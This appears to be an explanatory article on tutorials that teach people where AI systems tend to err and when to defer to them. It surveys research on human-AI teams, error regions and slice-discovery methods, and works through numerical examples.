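# Tutorials that teach people where an AI system makes mistakes

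## What the tutorials teach and why overall accuracy may not be enough

Even an AI system that is usually right tends to do worse on some kinds of cases than on others. Several research groups have built short tutorials that show people where a system tends to do worse before they start working with it. The researchers hope people will then accept more of the system's good answers and fewer of its bad ones. The tutorials cover systems such as image classifiers and chatbots, and the papers often call this training "onboarding", after the induction for new employees.

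Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built such a tutorial for spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs. In one lesson, the learner might see a highway at night and the AI's prediction, then answer yes, answer no, or press a button to use the AI's answer. The learner then finds out whether they were right and whether the AI was right. Finally, the learner gets a description of the larger group of pictures this one belongs to, and advice on whether to use the AI for that group. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* gives the advice for this example as "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night".

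That wording is a journalist's illustration. The descriptions in the study were less neat. One covered traffic scenes, "mostly highways at night and during clear weather", with a mix of vehicles, lights and signs. Some lessons also encourage people to use the AI more. In a second tutorial by the same researchers, about a chatbot that answers exam questions, learners read that they should rely on the AI for marketing questions, where it had scored 92% and people had scored 40%.

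### Deferring to the AI

In all of this work, an AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The software recommends for or against a costly special outpatient programme for each patient, and the doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation. Deferring to the AI means accepting its answer as one's own.

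Real doctors can use an AI's answer, ignore it, or let it shift their opinion a little. Mozannar and colleagues include the third option in their framework and call it collaborating with the AI, but they teach only the choice between the first two and leave collaboration to future work.

An earlier paper, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, puts the choice into mathematical form. A function r takes everything the person sees on a case, including the AI's message, and returns 1 for "defer" and 0 for "decide alone". The expected loss of the pair then splits into the AI's mistakes on the cases where r is 1 and the person's mistakes on the cases where r is 0. In terms of accuracy instead of loss, that is:

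team accuracy = (share of cases deferred × the AI's accuracy on those cases) + (share of cases kept × the person's accuracy on those cases)

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Both accuracies on the right-hand side depend on which cases the person hands over, so neither is an overall average. A tutorial tries to change which cases those are.

In any single case, a person should defer to the AI if it is more likely to be right than they are. This can be true even in an error region, a recognisable group of cases on which the AI is wrong much more often than it is overall. The chatbot in the exam tutorial got only 43% of machine-learning questions right, but the questions had four options each, so someone who knows nothing about machine learning and guesses will get about 25%. That person should take the AI's answer, though someone with a degree in the subject probably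 should not. An expert who always ignores the AI in an error region will still occasionally reject a correct answer.

Two kinds of mistake follow from this: overreliance is deferring to the AI when one's own judgement would have done better, and underreliance is not deferring when the AI would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers commonly use "overreliance" more loosely, for any case where a person adopts a wrong output or hands over a task they should have kept. By the first of those criteria, the guesser above overrelies every time the chatbot is wrong, even though she would have done worse alone. The narrower definition seems more useful for judging a tutorial, because it compares what the person did with what she could have done instead.

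Reliance in either sense is a behavior rather than a feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues separate it from trust because trust is only one influence on how much a person intends to rely on a system. The wish to save time is another, and a tired user may copy an answer she does not much believe.

### Beliefs about where the AI fails

The tutorials are meant to improve a person's mental model of the AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes a mental model in general as a simplified picture of some part of the world, which a person uses to make sense of new things and predict what will happen next. Here the term covers only a person's beliefs about when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Those beliefs can be accurate even if the person has no idea how the software works.

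Bansal and colleagues contrast two functions. The first, which they call the AI's error boundary, labels each input "correct" or "incorrect" according to whether the AI gets it right. The second, the person's mental model, labels each input "trust" or "don't trust" based on the features the person can see. She risks accepting a bad recommendation when she trusts the AI and it is wrong, and rejecting a good one when she distrusts it and it is right. The person and the AI may also have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient never takes his tablets, which is missing from the electronic record that the software reads.

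People come to a tutorial with some idea of when to rely on the AI, so designers also have to consider prior reliance, meaning how a person would use the AI before any tutorial. If people already ignore the AI on night-time highways, a lesson that tells them to do so is correct but doesn't help them. When Mozannar and colleagues search for regions to teach, they therefore score each candidate on its gain, which is the losses people would incur in that region by carrying on as before minus the losses they would incur by following the new rule. They estimate the first term from data on when people press the "use AI" button without any training.

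### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

A simpler alternative to a tutorial is to give users a stated accuracy, a single overall figure such as "this AI is right 90% of the time". Users learn from this how often the AI errs, but not where.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and the person working with it would be right on 80% of cases of any kind. If those two numbers are all she has, her best policy is to defer every time, and the team scores 90. Now suppose all ten errors fall within a group of 15 cases that she could learn to recognise. The AI is right on five of those 15 and on all of the other 85. If she decides the 15 herself she gets about 12 of them right, and the team scores 97. If instead the ten errors lie scattered at random, there is no such group to learn. Deciding any 15 cases herself would drag the expected score down to 88.5. The stated accuracy is 90% in both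 situations, though the right behaviour differs. (The numbers are invented, and the clean split flatters the tutorial.)

Stated accuracy can still be useful, because people know something about their own weak spots. Mozannar and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, suggest as a simple guess that an untrained person defers to the AI whenever her own chance of being wrong on a case exceeds some threshold, which might be the AI's overall error rate. Someone who is told the AI is 90% accurate would then defer on every case where she is less than 90% sure. This is a sensible way to apply one number to single cases, and it may be hard to beat when the AI's errors have no pattern. It works poorly when she is unsure and the AI is also bad at the case, or when she is fairly sure but the AI is nearly perfect.

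Real AI systems can be much more accurate on some questions than on others. Before the lessons, Mozannar and colleagues gave participants a human-AI card, a one-page summary of the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy. The card for the exam tutorial listed overall accuracy as 69% for the AI and about 50% for people. The AI's accuracy by subject ranged from 86% on psychology and sociology to 42% on "global facts" (questions about worldwide statistics). A user who saw only the 69% would have had no reason to treat those two subjects differently. The spread is this wide partly because the researchers deliberately picked five subjects where the AI did much better than its average and five where it did much worse.

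The traffic-light card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% overall, 86% on images with no traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 90% on images with more than five. A user can hardly act on these large differences, because to know that an image contains one to four traffic lights she must already have found them, which is the task itself. Teaching people about a region with a high error rate therefore helps only if they can tell that a case belongs to it before knowing the answer.

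Bansal and colleagues argue that two systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team performance, partly because it can be easier for people to learn where one of them fails.

### Explanations and feedback during work

A tutorial on error regions differs from the explanations that many AI tools already provide. An explanation gives some account of why the AI made one prediction. In the traffic-light task, the AI drew a box around the supposed light, and in the exam task, the chatbot added a sentence defending its answer. A tutorial covers groups of cases and comes before the work starts. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) use the term "behavior descriptions" for this kind of information, meaning details of how an AI performs on specific subgroups of cases.

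The case against relying on explanations alone is that users must still work out when to trust the AI. Mozannar and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that an explanation does not show people how to weigh their own prediction against the AI's, and that it cannot account for what the person knows and the AI does not. Bansal and colleagues add that an explanation may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and that checking it may take as long as solving the problem from scratch. Explanations can still help. A box drawn around a tree strongly suggests that the AI has made a mistake on that image, and a rule about groups of images could not provide that hint. Explanations are also easy to combine with lessons, and participants in both tasks saw the explanations whether or not they had taken the lessons.

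People can learn where an AI makes mistakes by using it, provided they find out afterwards whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues studied this with a game in which a fictional AI named Marvin inspects objects on an assembly line. Players earn 4 cents for accepting Marvin's verdict when it is right, lose 16 cents for accepting it when it is wrong, and get nothing if they press a button that computes the answer. Accepting therefore earns money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

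For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override him on small red circles. She then wrongly trusted him on small blue circles several times before learning to override him on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, she settled on the rule that he was unreliable on small circles of any colour. She made most of her wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds, while a tutorial could have given her the rule in one sentence.

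Those rounds cost a few cents each in a game, but in a hospital each one involves a patient, and the feedback is worse. A doctor has to wait 30 days to find out whether a 30-day readmission forecast was right. If she enrolled the patient in the outpatient programme and he stayed well, she still can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the programme worked. However, feedback at work comes from the cases the person actually sees and continues if the AI changes, while a tutorial is limited to the data its designers had when they wrote it.

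Mozannar and colleagues also tested a dashboard that shows the relevant rule beside the AI's answer while the person works. They tested it with and without the lessons, so its effects need to be considered separately from the tutorial's.

### Four stages

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides making such a tutorial into four stages. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.

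1. The designers choose an AI and a set of test cases, and split the cases by whether the AI got them right.
2. An automatic method looks for what the wrong cases have in common and describes it in words. Stringham and colleagues call these descriptions failure patterns.
3. The designers turn each description into a guideline and teach it, with practice questions. "Linear equations in one variable" becomes "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable".
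4. A study with users measures whether the teaching worked.

A fault in an early stage carries through to the end. If the test cases contain no example of a weakness, no later stage can find or teach it. If the descriptions are vague or wrong, people may learn them perfectly and still decide badly. At the last stage, the result can depend on the choice of measure. A person may correctly see that the AI is about to fail but be unable to answer the question herself. A test of error prediction, in which she only has to say whether the AI will get the case wrong, would show what she learned, but her team accuracy won't.

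The scheme is somewhat narrower than the tutorial that inspired it. Stringham and colleagues focus on overreliance and assume the worst case, in which people use the AI unless warned not to. Mozannar and colleagues look for any region where people's prior reliance needs correcting, including regions where people use the AI too little. The marketing lesson comes from a region of underuse, which a search for only the AI's failures would not have found.

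The sections below first cover whether a tutorial could help at all with a given AI and a given group of users. They then cover the stages in the order above and, after the experiments, how to keep the lessons correct when the AI changes.

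## Working out whether a tutorial could help

Before writing any lessons, a designer can estimate the most a tutorial could achieve. She needs test cases with known answers, the AI's answers to them, and a rough idea of how well people do on the same cases without help.

Suppose an AI has answered 2,000 cases. It is right on 95% of the 1,500 cases of type A and on 35% of the 500 cases of type B. That makes 1,425 + 175 = 1,600 right answers, or 80%. The people who will work with it are right 70% of the time on both types. (All of these numbers are invented.)

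| What people do | Right on type A | Right on type B | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case alone | 1,050 | 350 | 70% |
| Always defer | 1,425 | 175 | 80% |
| Defer on type A only | 1,425 | 350 | 88.75% |
| Recognise 60% of B, mistake 20% of A for B | 1,350 | 280 | 81.5% |
| Defer on type A only, but are right on just 30% of B | 1,425 | 150 | 78.75% |

Someone who knows only the overall figures does best by always deferring. Perfect knowledge of the two types adds 8.75 points over that policy. A lesson about the types can't add more than that unless it also makes people better at the task itself.

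Most of those points disappear if people can't tell the types apart reliably. In the fourth row, people correctly keep 300 type B cases for themselves, but they also keep 300 type A cases by mistake, because type A is three times as large. Each B case they keep gains 0.35 of a right answer on average (70% minus 35%), and each A case they keep loses 0.25 (95% minus 70%):

gain over always deferring = (300 × 0.35) − (300 × 0.25) = 30 cases, or 1.5 points

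If people mistook 28% of the A cases for B instead of 20%, the gain would be zero. So even an accurate warning can have no benefit if people apply it too widely.

In the last row, people recognise every type B case but are worse at them than the AI. Deciding type B themselves lowers the score to 78.75%, so they should go back to deferring on everything. Knowing the region could still help if they had someone else to ask. A colleague who is right on 90% of type B would bring the total to 93.75%. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to guide users who recognise that they should not use the AI but can't do the task themselves.

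The gain also depends on how people relied on the AI before the tutorial. Those who already behave as in the fourth row start at 81.5% rather than 80%, so a tutorial can add less. A small pilot can check all of this. A few users answer some cases of each type alone, say when they would use the AI, and then try to sort new cases into A and B after reading a one-sentence description.

### Coverage and error ratio

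Real test data rarely come divided into two neat types, so a designer has to choose among many candidate groups. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for this:

coverage = the AI's wrong answers in the group ÷ all the AI's wrong answers

error ratio = the AI's wrong answers in the group ÷ the AI's right answers in the group

Type B contains 325 of the AI's 400 errors, so its coverage is about 81%. Its error ratio is 325/175, or about 1.86. Type A's coverage is 19%, and its error ratio is 0.05.

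Coverage and error ratio can each mislead when used alone. The group "all cases" covers 100% of the errors, but its error ratio is only 0.25 and it gives people nothing to act on. Stringham and colleagues give the more realistic example of "complex problem solving", which might include both many errors and many correct answers. A group of five B cases that the AI got wrong every time has the highest possible error ratio, but it covers only about 1% of the errors. A user would have to memorise dozens of such groups to gain much.

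Coverage also limits the benefit. If people started by always deferring to the AI and then got every type B case right, team accuracy would rise by coverage times the AI's overall error rate, here 81.25% of 20%, or 16.25 points. If they got 70% of those cases right, the gain would be the 8.75 points in the table. Neither measure accounts for how good people are at the task, so a group can score very well on both even when teaching people about it wouldn't help, as in the last row.

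The error ratio at which a person should take over from the AI depends partly on that person's skill. If all mistakes are equally bad, she should take over when the AI's error ratio in a group exceeds her own ratio of wrong to right answers. That threshold is 30/70, or about 0.43, for someone who is right 70% of the time, but only about 0.11 for an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert therefore has reason to learn about groups that a novice should ignore.

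Whether errors are frequent enough to teach also depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues point out that an error ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might seem too low to teach in many settings but could matter in medical diagnosis. In the Marvin game described earlier, the break-even accuracy of 80% corresponds to a ratio of 0.25. Stringham and colleagues recommend agreeing on the threshold with the people who have a stake in the decisions, or testing the teaching at several thresholds. Testing several is more thorough but could be very expensive, because each threshold needs its own user study.

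### Whether real errors form groups

Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of questions worth teaching in two labelled collections. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by 49 curriculum standards such as solving linear equations in one variable. MMLU, which was used for the chatbot tutorial, has multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was 0.5 or more, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong.

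| Questions | Model | Groups at 0.5 or more | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo | all 5 | 100% |

So there were groups to teach, but their value varied a lot. A GPT-4o user would have had only one pattern to remember, which Stringham and colleagues count as an advantage, but that pattern covered just over one in ten of the model's errors. If the model got one problem in ten wrong, even a user who never made a mistake herself would have gained only about one percentage point of accuracy from the lesson.

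In the mathematics row, by contrast, every subject passed the threshold, so a tutorial had no difference between subjects to teach. Advice not to use the AI for mathematics might help someone with a mixed exam paper, but it can't help a mathematics student decide which questions to use it for. In the rest of MMLU, some subjects in philosophy, law, physics and chemistry met the criteria, but none in history or biology did.

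The counts for MathCAMPS may be slightly low because Stringham and colleagues left out one standard with 0% accuracy. Dividing by zero right answers would have given an infinite ratio and skewed the comparison. For a tutorial, though, a skill the AI never gets right would be an ideal lesson. Stringham and colleagues also point out that searching by existing labels can miss groups that cut across those labels. Finding groups without labels is a separate and harder problem.

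GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are now old models, and a weakness that was easy to describe in an old model may be gone in a newer one. In *FailureScope* (2026), smaller open models failed every problem in a group of word problems about people's ages, while the commercial models, including GPT-5.4, failed between 0% and 20% of them. A warning about age problems would therefore be excellent advice for users of the smaller models but bad advice for users of the commercial ones. The commercial models did fail most of the tasks that *FailureScope* labels "frontier-hard", but users can't easily tell which tasks those are.

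*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the trend across model generations. Its software writes new questions, checks the correct answers with tools such as web search, and concentrates on questions that the model gets wrong. It then groups similar failures and describes each group in words. Across 12 models, those with higher error rates had more groups of failures. In the GPT and Mistral families, newer models had fewer, tighter groups in more specialised areas, such as hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics. Most users would never need a lesson about hyperfine splitting, however accurate. And because the software searches for failures, its groups don't show what share of a model's errors in ordinary use a lesson could cover.

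Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested whether apparent groups in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, were more than chance. In one half of the data, they looked for properties that went with a higher or lower error rate, and randomly shuffled the labels to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. They then required a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction in the other half. These checks matter because the worst of many candidate groups will look bad partly by luck.

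Repantis and colleagues built a task in which the model had to find a code by looking things up across linked tables. It failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of look-ups and 7.5% of the others. This works out to long chains accounting for 52 of its 58 errors, a coverage of about 90%, with an error ratio of 1.86. That matches type B almost exactly, but they had deliberately made the long-chain questions difficult.

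On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115 questions), none of the tested properties passed. The samples were small, so the method could have missed moderate differences. In simulations, it found a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and a difference of roughly 36 to 47 points about 80% of the time. It would probably have found a gap as large as the 60 points between types A and B, if one of the listed properties marked that gap.

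Some recent work has found patterns in the kinds of mistakes an AI makes rather than in which cases it gets wrong. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on implied meaning in Indian languages. When the models chose a wrong answer, they picked the literal meaning 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Users could usefully learn from this to be suspicious of literal readings, although the pattern doesn't identify which questions to avoid.

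*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorted the failures of AI research agents, which carry out whole research tasks, into 45 patterns. It traced at most 13.0% of the failures to any single mechanism. The patterns include failing to stop at a critical flaw and leaving contrary evidence unaddressed. A user can check finished work for these faults, but knowing about them doesn't help her decide which tasks to give an agent.

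Recent models still fail in patterns, but none of these studies measured what share of a leading model's errors in everyday work falls into groups that a user could recognise. The MathCAMPS figures can't substitute for that measurement, so a designer has to measure coverage and error ratio on her own AI and cases.

### Error boundaries that people can learn

Even a group with high coverage and a high error ratio may be hard to learn. Bansal and colleagues tested this with the Marvin game. They hired 25 online workers for each version and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless players, leaving about 19. Players could always press the button for the right answer, so their scores depended only on learning when to accept Marvin's verdict.

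Players did better with simple rules. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the objects had more visible features, since more features allow more possible rules. But with the number of features held fixed, players did better when the rule named more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific, so a rule that is simple in their sense isn't necessarily broad.

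Bansal and colleagues then made the boundary fuzzy:

| Marvin's failure rate inside the region | Failure rate outside it | Players making the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 85% or 70% | 0% | rose over time towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | stayed close to 50% |

Players gradually learned where the region was when Marvin failed only inside it, although a fuzzier region made it harder for them to trust him when he was right. They barely improved when he also failed outside it.

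The invented AI fails on 65% of type B and 5% of type A, so its errors also fall on both sides of the boundary. People would probably struggle to discover type B by trial and error, which is an argument for telling them about it. But someone who has learned the rule will still see the AI get about a third of B cases right and a few A cases wrong, and may start to doubt the rule. Bansal and colleagues gave nobody a tutorial, so we can't tell from their experiment how well people would keep trusting a taught rule after seeing these exceptions. Removing the lowest scorers may also have made learning look easier than it is, since some of them may have been honest players who never found the rule.

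Fuzzy boundaries have several causes. Bansal and colleagues mention that two cases may differ for the AI but look identical to the person, and that some outcomes are partly random. A chatbot can also give inconsistent answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI errors into bias, a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer, and variance, a tendency to choose inconsistently. Where variance dominates, a chatbot may answer the same question correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow. A designer can still teach people how unreliable the AI is on such questions, but this won't help them spot individual mistakes.

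### Alternatives to a tutorial

The obvious alternative is to fix the AI. If developers could raise its accuracy on type B to 95%, the AI alone would score 95%, well above the 88.75% that a perfect tutorial could reach. Cabrera, Perer and Hong argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that this is often impractical. Developers can't edit a neural network the way they correct a line of ordinary code, and developers interviewed by other researchers said that fixing one problem often caused failures elsewhere. The necessary training data, such as recordings of less common accents, can be expensive or hard to find. Cabrera and colleagues therefore see descriptions of an AI's behaviour as an interim solution while developers work on a repair.

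That reply may be weaker now than it was in 2023. Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures their software had found. Both models improved on sets of error-prone questions, with gains growing up to about 150 to 200 training examples, and their scores on general benchmarks stayed stable. This is evidence that people can repair a model's failures if they have access to the model and can check which answers are right, but a hospital or school that rents a chatbot usually can't retrain it.

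A buyer may be able to choose a different AI system. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing the system with more predictable errors when two have similar accuracy, and they argue that a slightly less accurate system can sometimes lead to better team performance. Suppose a rival AI gets every type A case right but only 60 of the 500 type B cases, making it 78% accurate, two points worse than the original. If people recognise every type B case and decide those cases themselves, the team gets 92.5% of all cases right, compared with 88.75% when using the original AI.

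Another option is to show the AI's confidence on each case. If the AI reported 95% on every type A case and 35% on every type B case, people could compare those figures with their own 70% accuracy and reach 88.75% without a tutorial on telling the types apart. But an AI that reported 80% on every case would be correct on average and still not help people decide when to rely on it. Bansal and colleagues also cite research showing that people have difficulty interpreting probabilities, and even a plain accuracy figure. Cabrera and colleagues suggest using confidence scores and descriptions together.

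Software can also decide, for each case, whether the AI or the person should answer, an approach called "learning to defer". In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) train the classifier together with the program that makes this choice, so that training focuses the classifier on the cases where people need it. They argue that people who get an AI's answer as a second opinion tend to rely on it when it is wrong, and that such teams rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A program also doesn't forget rules. If it recognised 95% of type B and mistook only 5% of type A for type B, the team would score about 87.4%, against 81.5% for the people in the fourth row of the table.

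The program's drawback is that every training case needs a human answer in addition to the true one, because the program has to learn where people make mistakes as well as where the AI does. For a chest X-ray, that could mean a consensus of three or more radiologists for the true answer and a separate reading by another radiologist. A tutorial needs some of the same information, but a rough estimate of people's accuracy in each group may be enough.

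Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 paper on teaching people when to defer gives several reasons to leave that choice with the person. Law or accountability may forbid a machine from making the final decision. Conditions may change after training, and a person can notice this and adapt. For example, a hospital may be unusually busy and its doctors may make more mistakes. The person may also have information about the case that the AI lacks. New experts can each learn to use the same AI in a way that suits their own abilities.

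These are good objections to software that makes the final decision, but they are weaker against software that only gives advice. A program could label a case as type B, remind the person that the AI is usually wrong on such cases, and leave the decision to her. She would still be responsible for the decision and could still use her extra knowledge, but she wouldn't have to recognise the region herself. A tutorial has a clearer advantage when the software can't identify the region, perhaps because doing so depends on something only the person can see, or when users can't add a label to their tool.

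## Finding the regions where the AI fails

A designer who decides a tutorial is worth making has to find the groups of cases it should cover. Researchers call this slice discovery when software does it. A "slice" is any group of cases, and an "error slice" is an error region.

### The data

The test cases must not come from the AI's training data. Models usually do better on examples they trained on, so a designer who reused those examples would overestimate the AI's accuracy and could miss a weakness.

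A designer can list the AI's errors by comparing its answers with the right answers. To choose lessons that improve decisions, the designer also needs to know what people answer alone on each case and whether they use the AI's answer when they can see it. For the traffic-light tutorial, Mozannar and colleagues collected both kinds of data from people who had taken no lessons.

Human answers are slow to collect. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to search about 7,000 images, but they had records of how people answered and whether they used the AI for only 400. They estimated both for the remaining images with random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees. They adjusted the estimates to match people's overall accuracy and overall reliance on the AI. The estimates could still be wrong for one kind of image, such as highways at night, and the search depends on differences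 between kinds of images.

They kept about 3,000 more images out of the search for later testing. A designer needs fresh cases like these to accurately measure how badly the AI performs in a region.

### Sorting by existing labels

The simplest approach is to sort the cases by an existing label, as Stringham and colleagues did with the school mathematics and exam questions. Most of the regions for the exam tutorial came from existing labels. Mozannar and colleagues searched the questions, the subject names and the chatbot's explanations separately, and report ten regions from the subject names and two from the explanations.

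Sorting cases by label gets harder as the number of labels grows. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) points out that checking one or two labels is straightforward, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no labels give 1,024 full combinations, many of which will contain very few cases.

A label can also appear related to the AI's error by chance. If a designer tests 100 unrelated labels at the usual 5% significance level, about five will pass. Mozannar and colleagues used this level to choose the subgroup figures for the traffic-light card, testing one label at a time for a difference from the AI's average error. They didn't correct for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that a correction might have removed many of the results.

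The data may also lack the label needed to find a group where the AI fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients in the training images already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and the software came to depend on the drain. It therefore often made mistakes on patients without one, who may still be waiting for treatment. Hospital records may not show whether a drain is visible in the X-ray, in which case nobody could find this group by sorting the records.

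### Clustering similar cases

Software can group cases without labels by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar items close together. For photographs, researchers often use CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions and puts images and text in the same embedding space.

K-means is one of the oldest ways to divide such a space into groups. The designer chooses the number of groups, and the program starts with that many centres. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its cases, and repeats both steps until little changes. In doing so it tries to minimise one quantity:

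sum over all cases of (distance from the case to the centre of its group)²

This formula doesn't include the AI's errors, so the designer counts them in each group afterwards and picks the groups with the highest error rates. This works if the embedding happens to separate the cases the AI gets wrong from those it gets right.

In a hypothetical example, the AI is wrong on 60 of 100 images of highways at night and on 15 of 300 images of highways by day. If K-means puts all these images in one group, the group has 75 errors in 400 images, or about 19%. The designer might overlook the group, or she might warn people about highways in general and lead them to reject many correct answers.

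### Domino and Spotlight

Domino also groups cases by their embeddings, but it takes the AI's mistakes into account while forming the groups. It assumes that each group has a typical position in the embedding space, a typical mix of true answers and a typical mix of AI answers. It then adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible. For one case, the quantity it calculates is:

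sum over groups of [share of cases in the group × P(embedding | group) × P(true answer | group)^γ × P(AI's answer | group)^γ]

Domino maximises the sum of the logarithms of this quantity over all cases. The setting γ (gamma) controls how much weight the answers get relative to the embedding. With γ at zero, the program clusters cases by their embeddings alone. With a high γ, it tends to form groups in which the AI makes the same kind of mistake, such as detecting traffic lights that aren't there. In the highway example, this could put the night-time errors in their own group.

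After maximising this formula, Domino ranks the groups by how far the AI's answers differ from the true ones, and returns the worst. Domino needs the ranking because a group of correct answers can fit the data just as well as a group with many errors.

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches for errors directly. It places a centre somewhere in the embedding space and gives each case a weight, which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 with distance. It then moves the centre and changes the width to solve this problem:

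maximise Σ(weight × loss) ÷ Σ(weight), with Σ(weight) at least S

The loss is larger when the AI is more confidently wrong, and the formula gives the average loss under the spotlight. Without the minimum size S, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst case. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights were too selective to show a common theme and the largest included too much, so they chose 2% for images and 5% for other data. To find more regions, the program reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

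For a program that labelled product reviews as positive or negative, one spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently called negative. Another picked out long-winded reviews of novels. The individual reviews with the highest loss were much less informative because most had the wrong rating, such as four or five stars on a complaint about a CD. A tutorial built from the AI's worst single errors could therefore teach people about mistakes in the data instead of the AI's own mistakes.

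Spotlight and Domino also need different access to the AI. In Spotlight, d'Eon and colleagues use embeddings from the AI's final hidden layer, which a customer who rents a chatbot can't see. Domino can use a separate embedding model, so it needs only the AI's answers.

### Tests with known error regions

Researchers can test slice discovery by creating a weakness on purpose, hiding the label that marks it, and checking whether the software finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the hidden groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and in others a misleading feature usually accompanied the right answer. Their method, Domino, found 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

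The tool built by Eyuboglu and colleagues is progress, but it missed nearly two thirds of the weaknesses they had planted themselves. On the photographs with misleading features, a very simple method, sorting cases by the true answer and the AI's answer, did better. The researchers warn that a tool like this could give people a false sense of security about the groups it fails to find.

More recent comparisons also give mixed results. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, tested several methods on four image collections with known error regions. They took the ten most typical images from the best-matching group and counted how many belonged to the known region:

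| Images | Domino | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 53% | 5% | 5% |
| Faces | 61% | 25% | 20% |
| Cats and dogs | 75% | 7% | 12% |
| Pairs of digits | 44% | 0% | 5% |

These figures are for ordinary neural networks. Konforti and colleagues suggest that K-means did badly because it doesn't take errors into account, and that Spotlight's results were worse because high loss alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. They were promoting a rival method, and they chose the number of groups for all three with the same automatic rule, so each might do better with careful tuning.

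Ten typical images can also give too favourable an impression of a group. On the birds, about half of Domino's ten most typical images came from the known region, compared with only 5% of the whole group. A designer might write a sensible rule from these ten images, but she could learn almost nothing about the cases it describes from the group's overall accuracy.

The rival method, CB-SLICE, scored between 78% and 100% on the same measure. It works only with concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict features people can name, such as a bird's size, and then use them to choose an answer. This lets CB-SLICE group mistakes by the features that caused them. These models need training images labeled for every feature, so the method is little help to someone preparing a tutorial for an ordinary chatbot.

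In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in experiments with artificial images that how well methods found a model's weaknesses also depended on the number of weaknesses and the features that defined them. Photographs with many objects add another difficulty, because an AI can detect one pedestrian and miss another in the same image. According to Zhang et al. (2025) in *GH-ESD*, existing methods still calculate errors for the whole image, which limits how well they can analyse failures on individual objects.

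### Searching for rules that improve decisions

Domino and Spotlight search for the AI's errors but don't factor in what people do. Mozannar and colleagues built on Spotlight to make IntegrAI-Discover, a program that searches for regions where a new rule would improve on how people already rely on the AI.

A region has a centre, a radius and a set of feature weights. The features are the numbers in a case's embedding plus the AI's advice, so a region can depend on what the AI answered as well as on the picture. A case belongs to the region if:

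√(Σ [feature weight × (case's value − centre's value)]²) < radius

The weights let the program ignore differences that don't matter. For example, an embedding might have two numbers, one for darkness and one for traffic. The region's centre is at 0.8 and 0.5, its radius is 0.2, and a new image is at 0.9 and 0.1. With both weights at 1, the image is about 0.41 from the centre, so it is outside the region. If the traffic weight drops to 0.1, the distance is about 0.11 and the image is inside, because the region now covers dark scenes with almost any amount of traffic. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have a simple meaning like these.

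The program tries both rules, "use the AI" and "ignore the AI", and calculates the gain of each over what people already do. Take 100 images on which the AI is right on 90 and people alone would be right on 70. People use the AI's answer a fifth of the time. If their use of it is unrelated to who is right, they currently get:

(0.2 × 90) + (0.8 × 70) = 74 right

They would get 90 right under the rule "use the AI", a gain of 16, and 70 right under "ignore the AI", a loss of 4.

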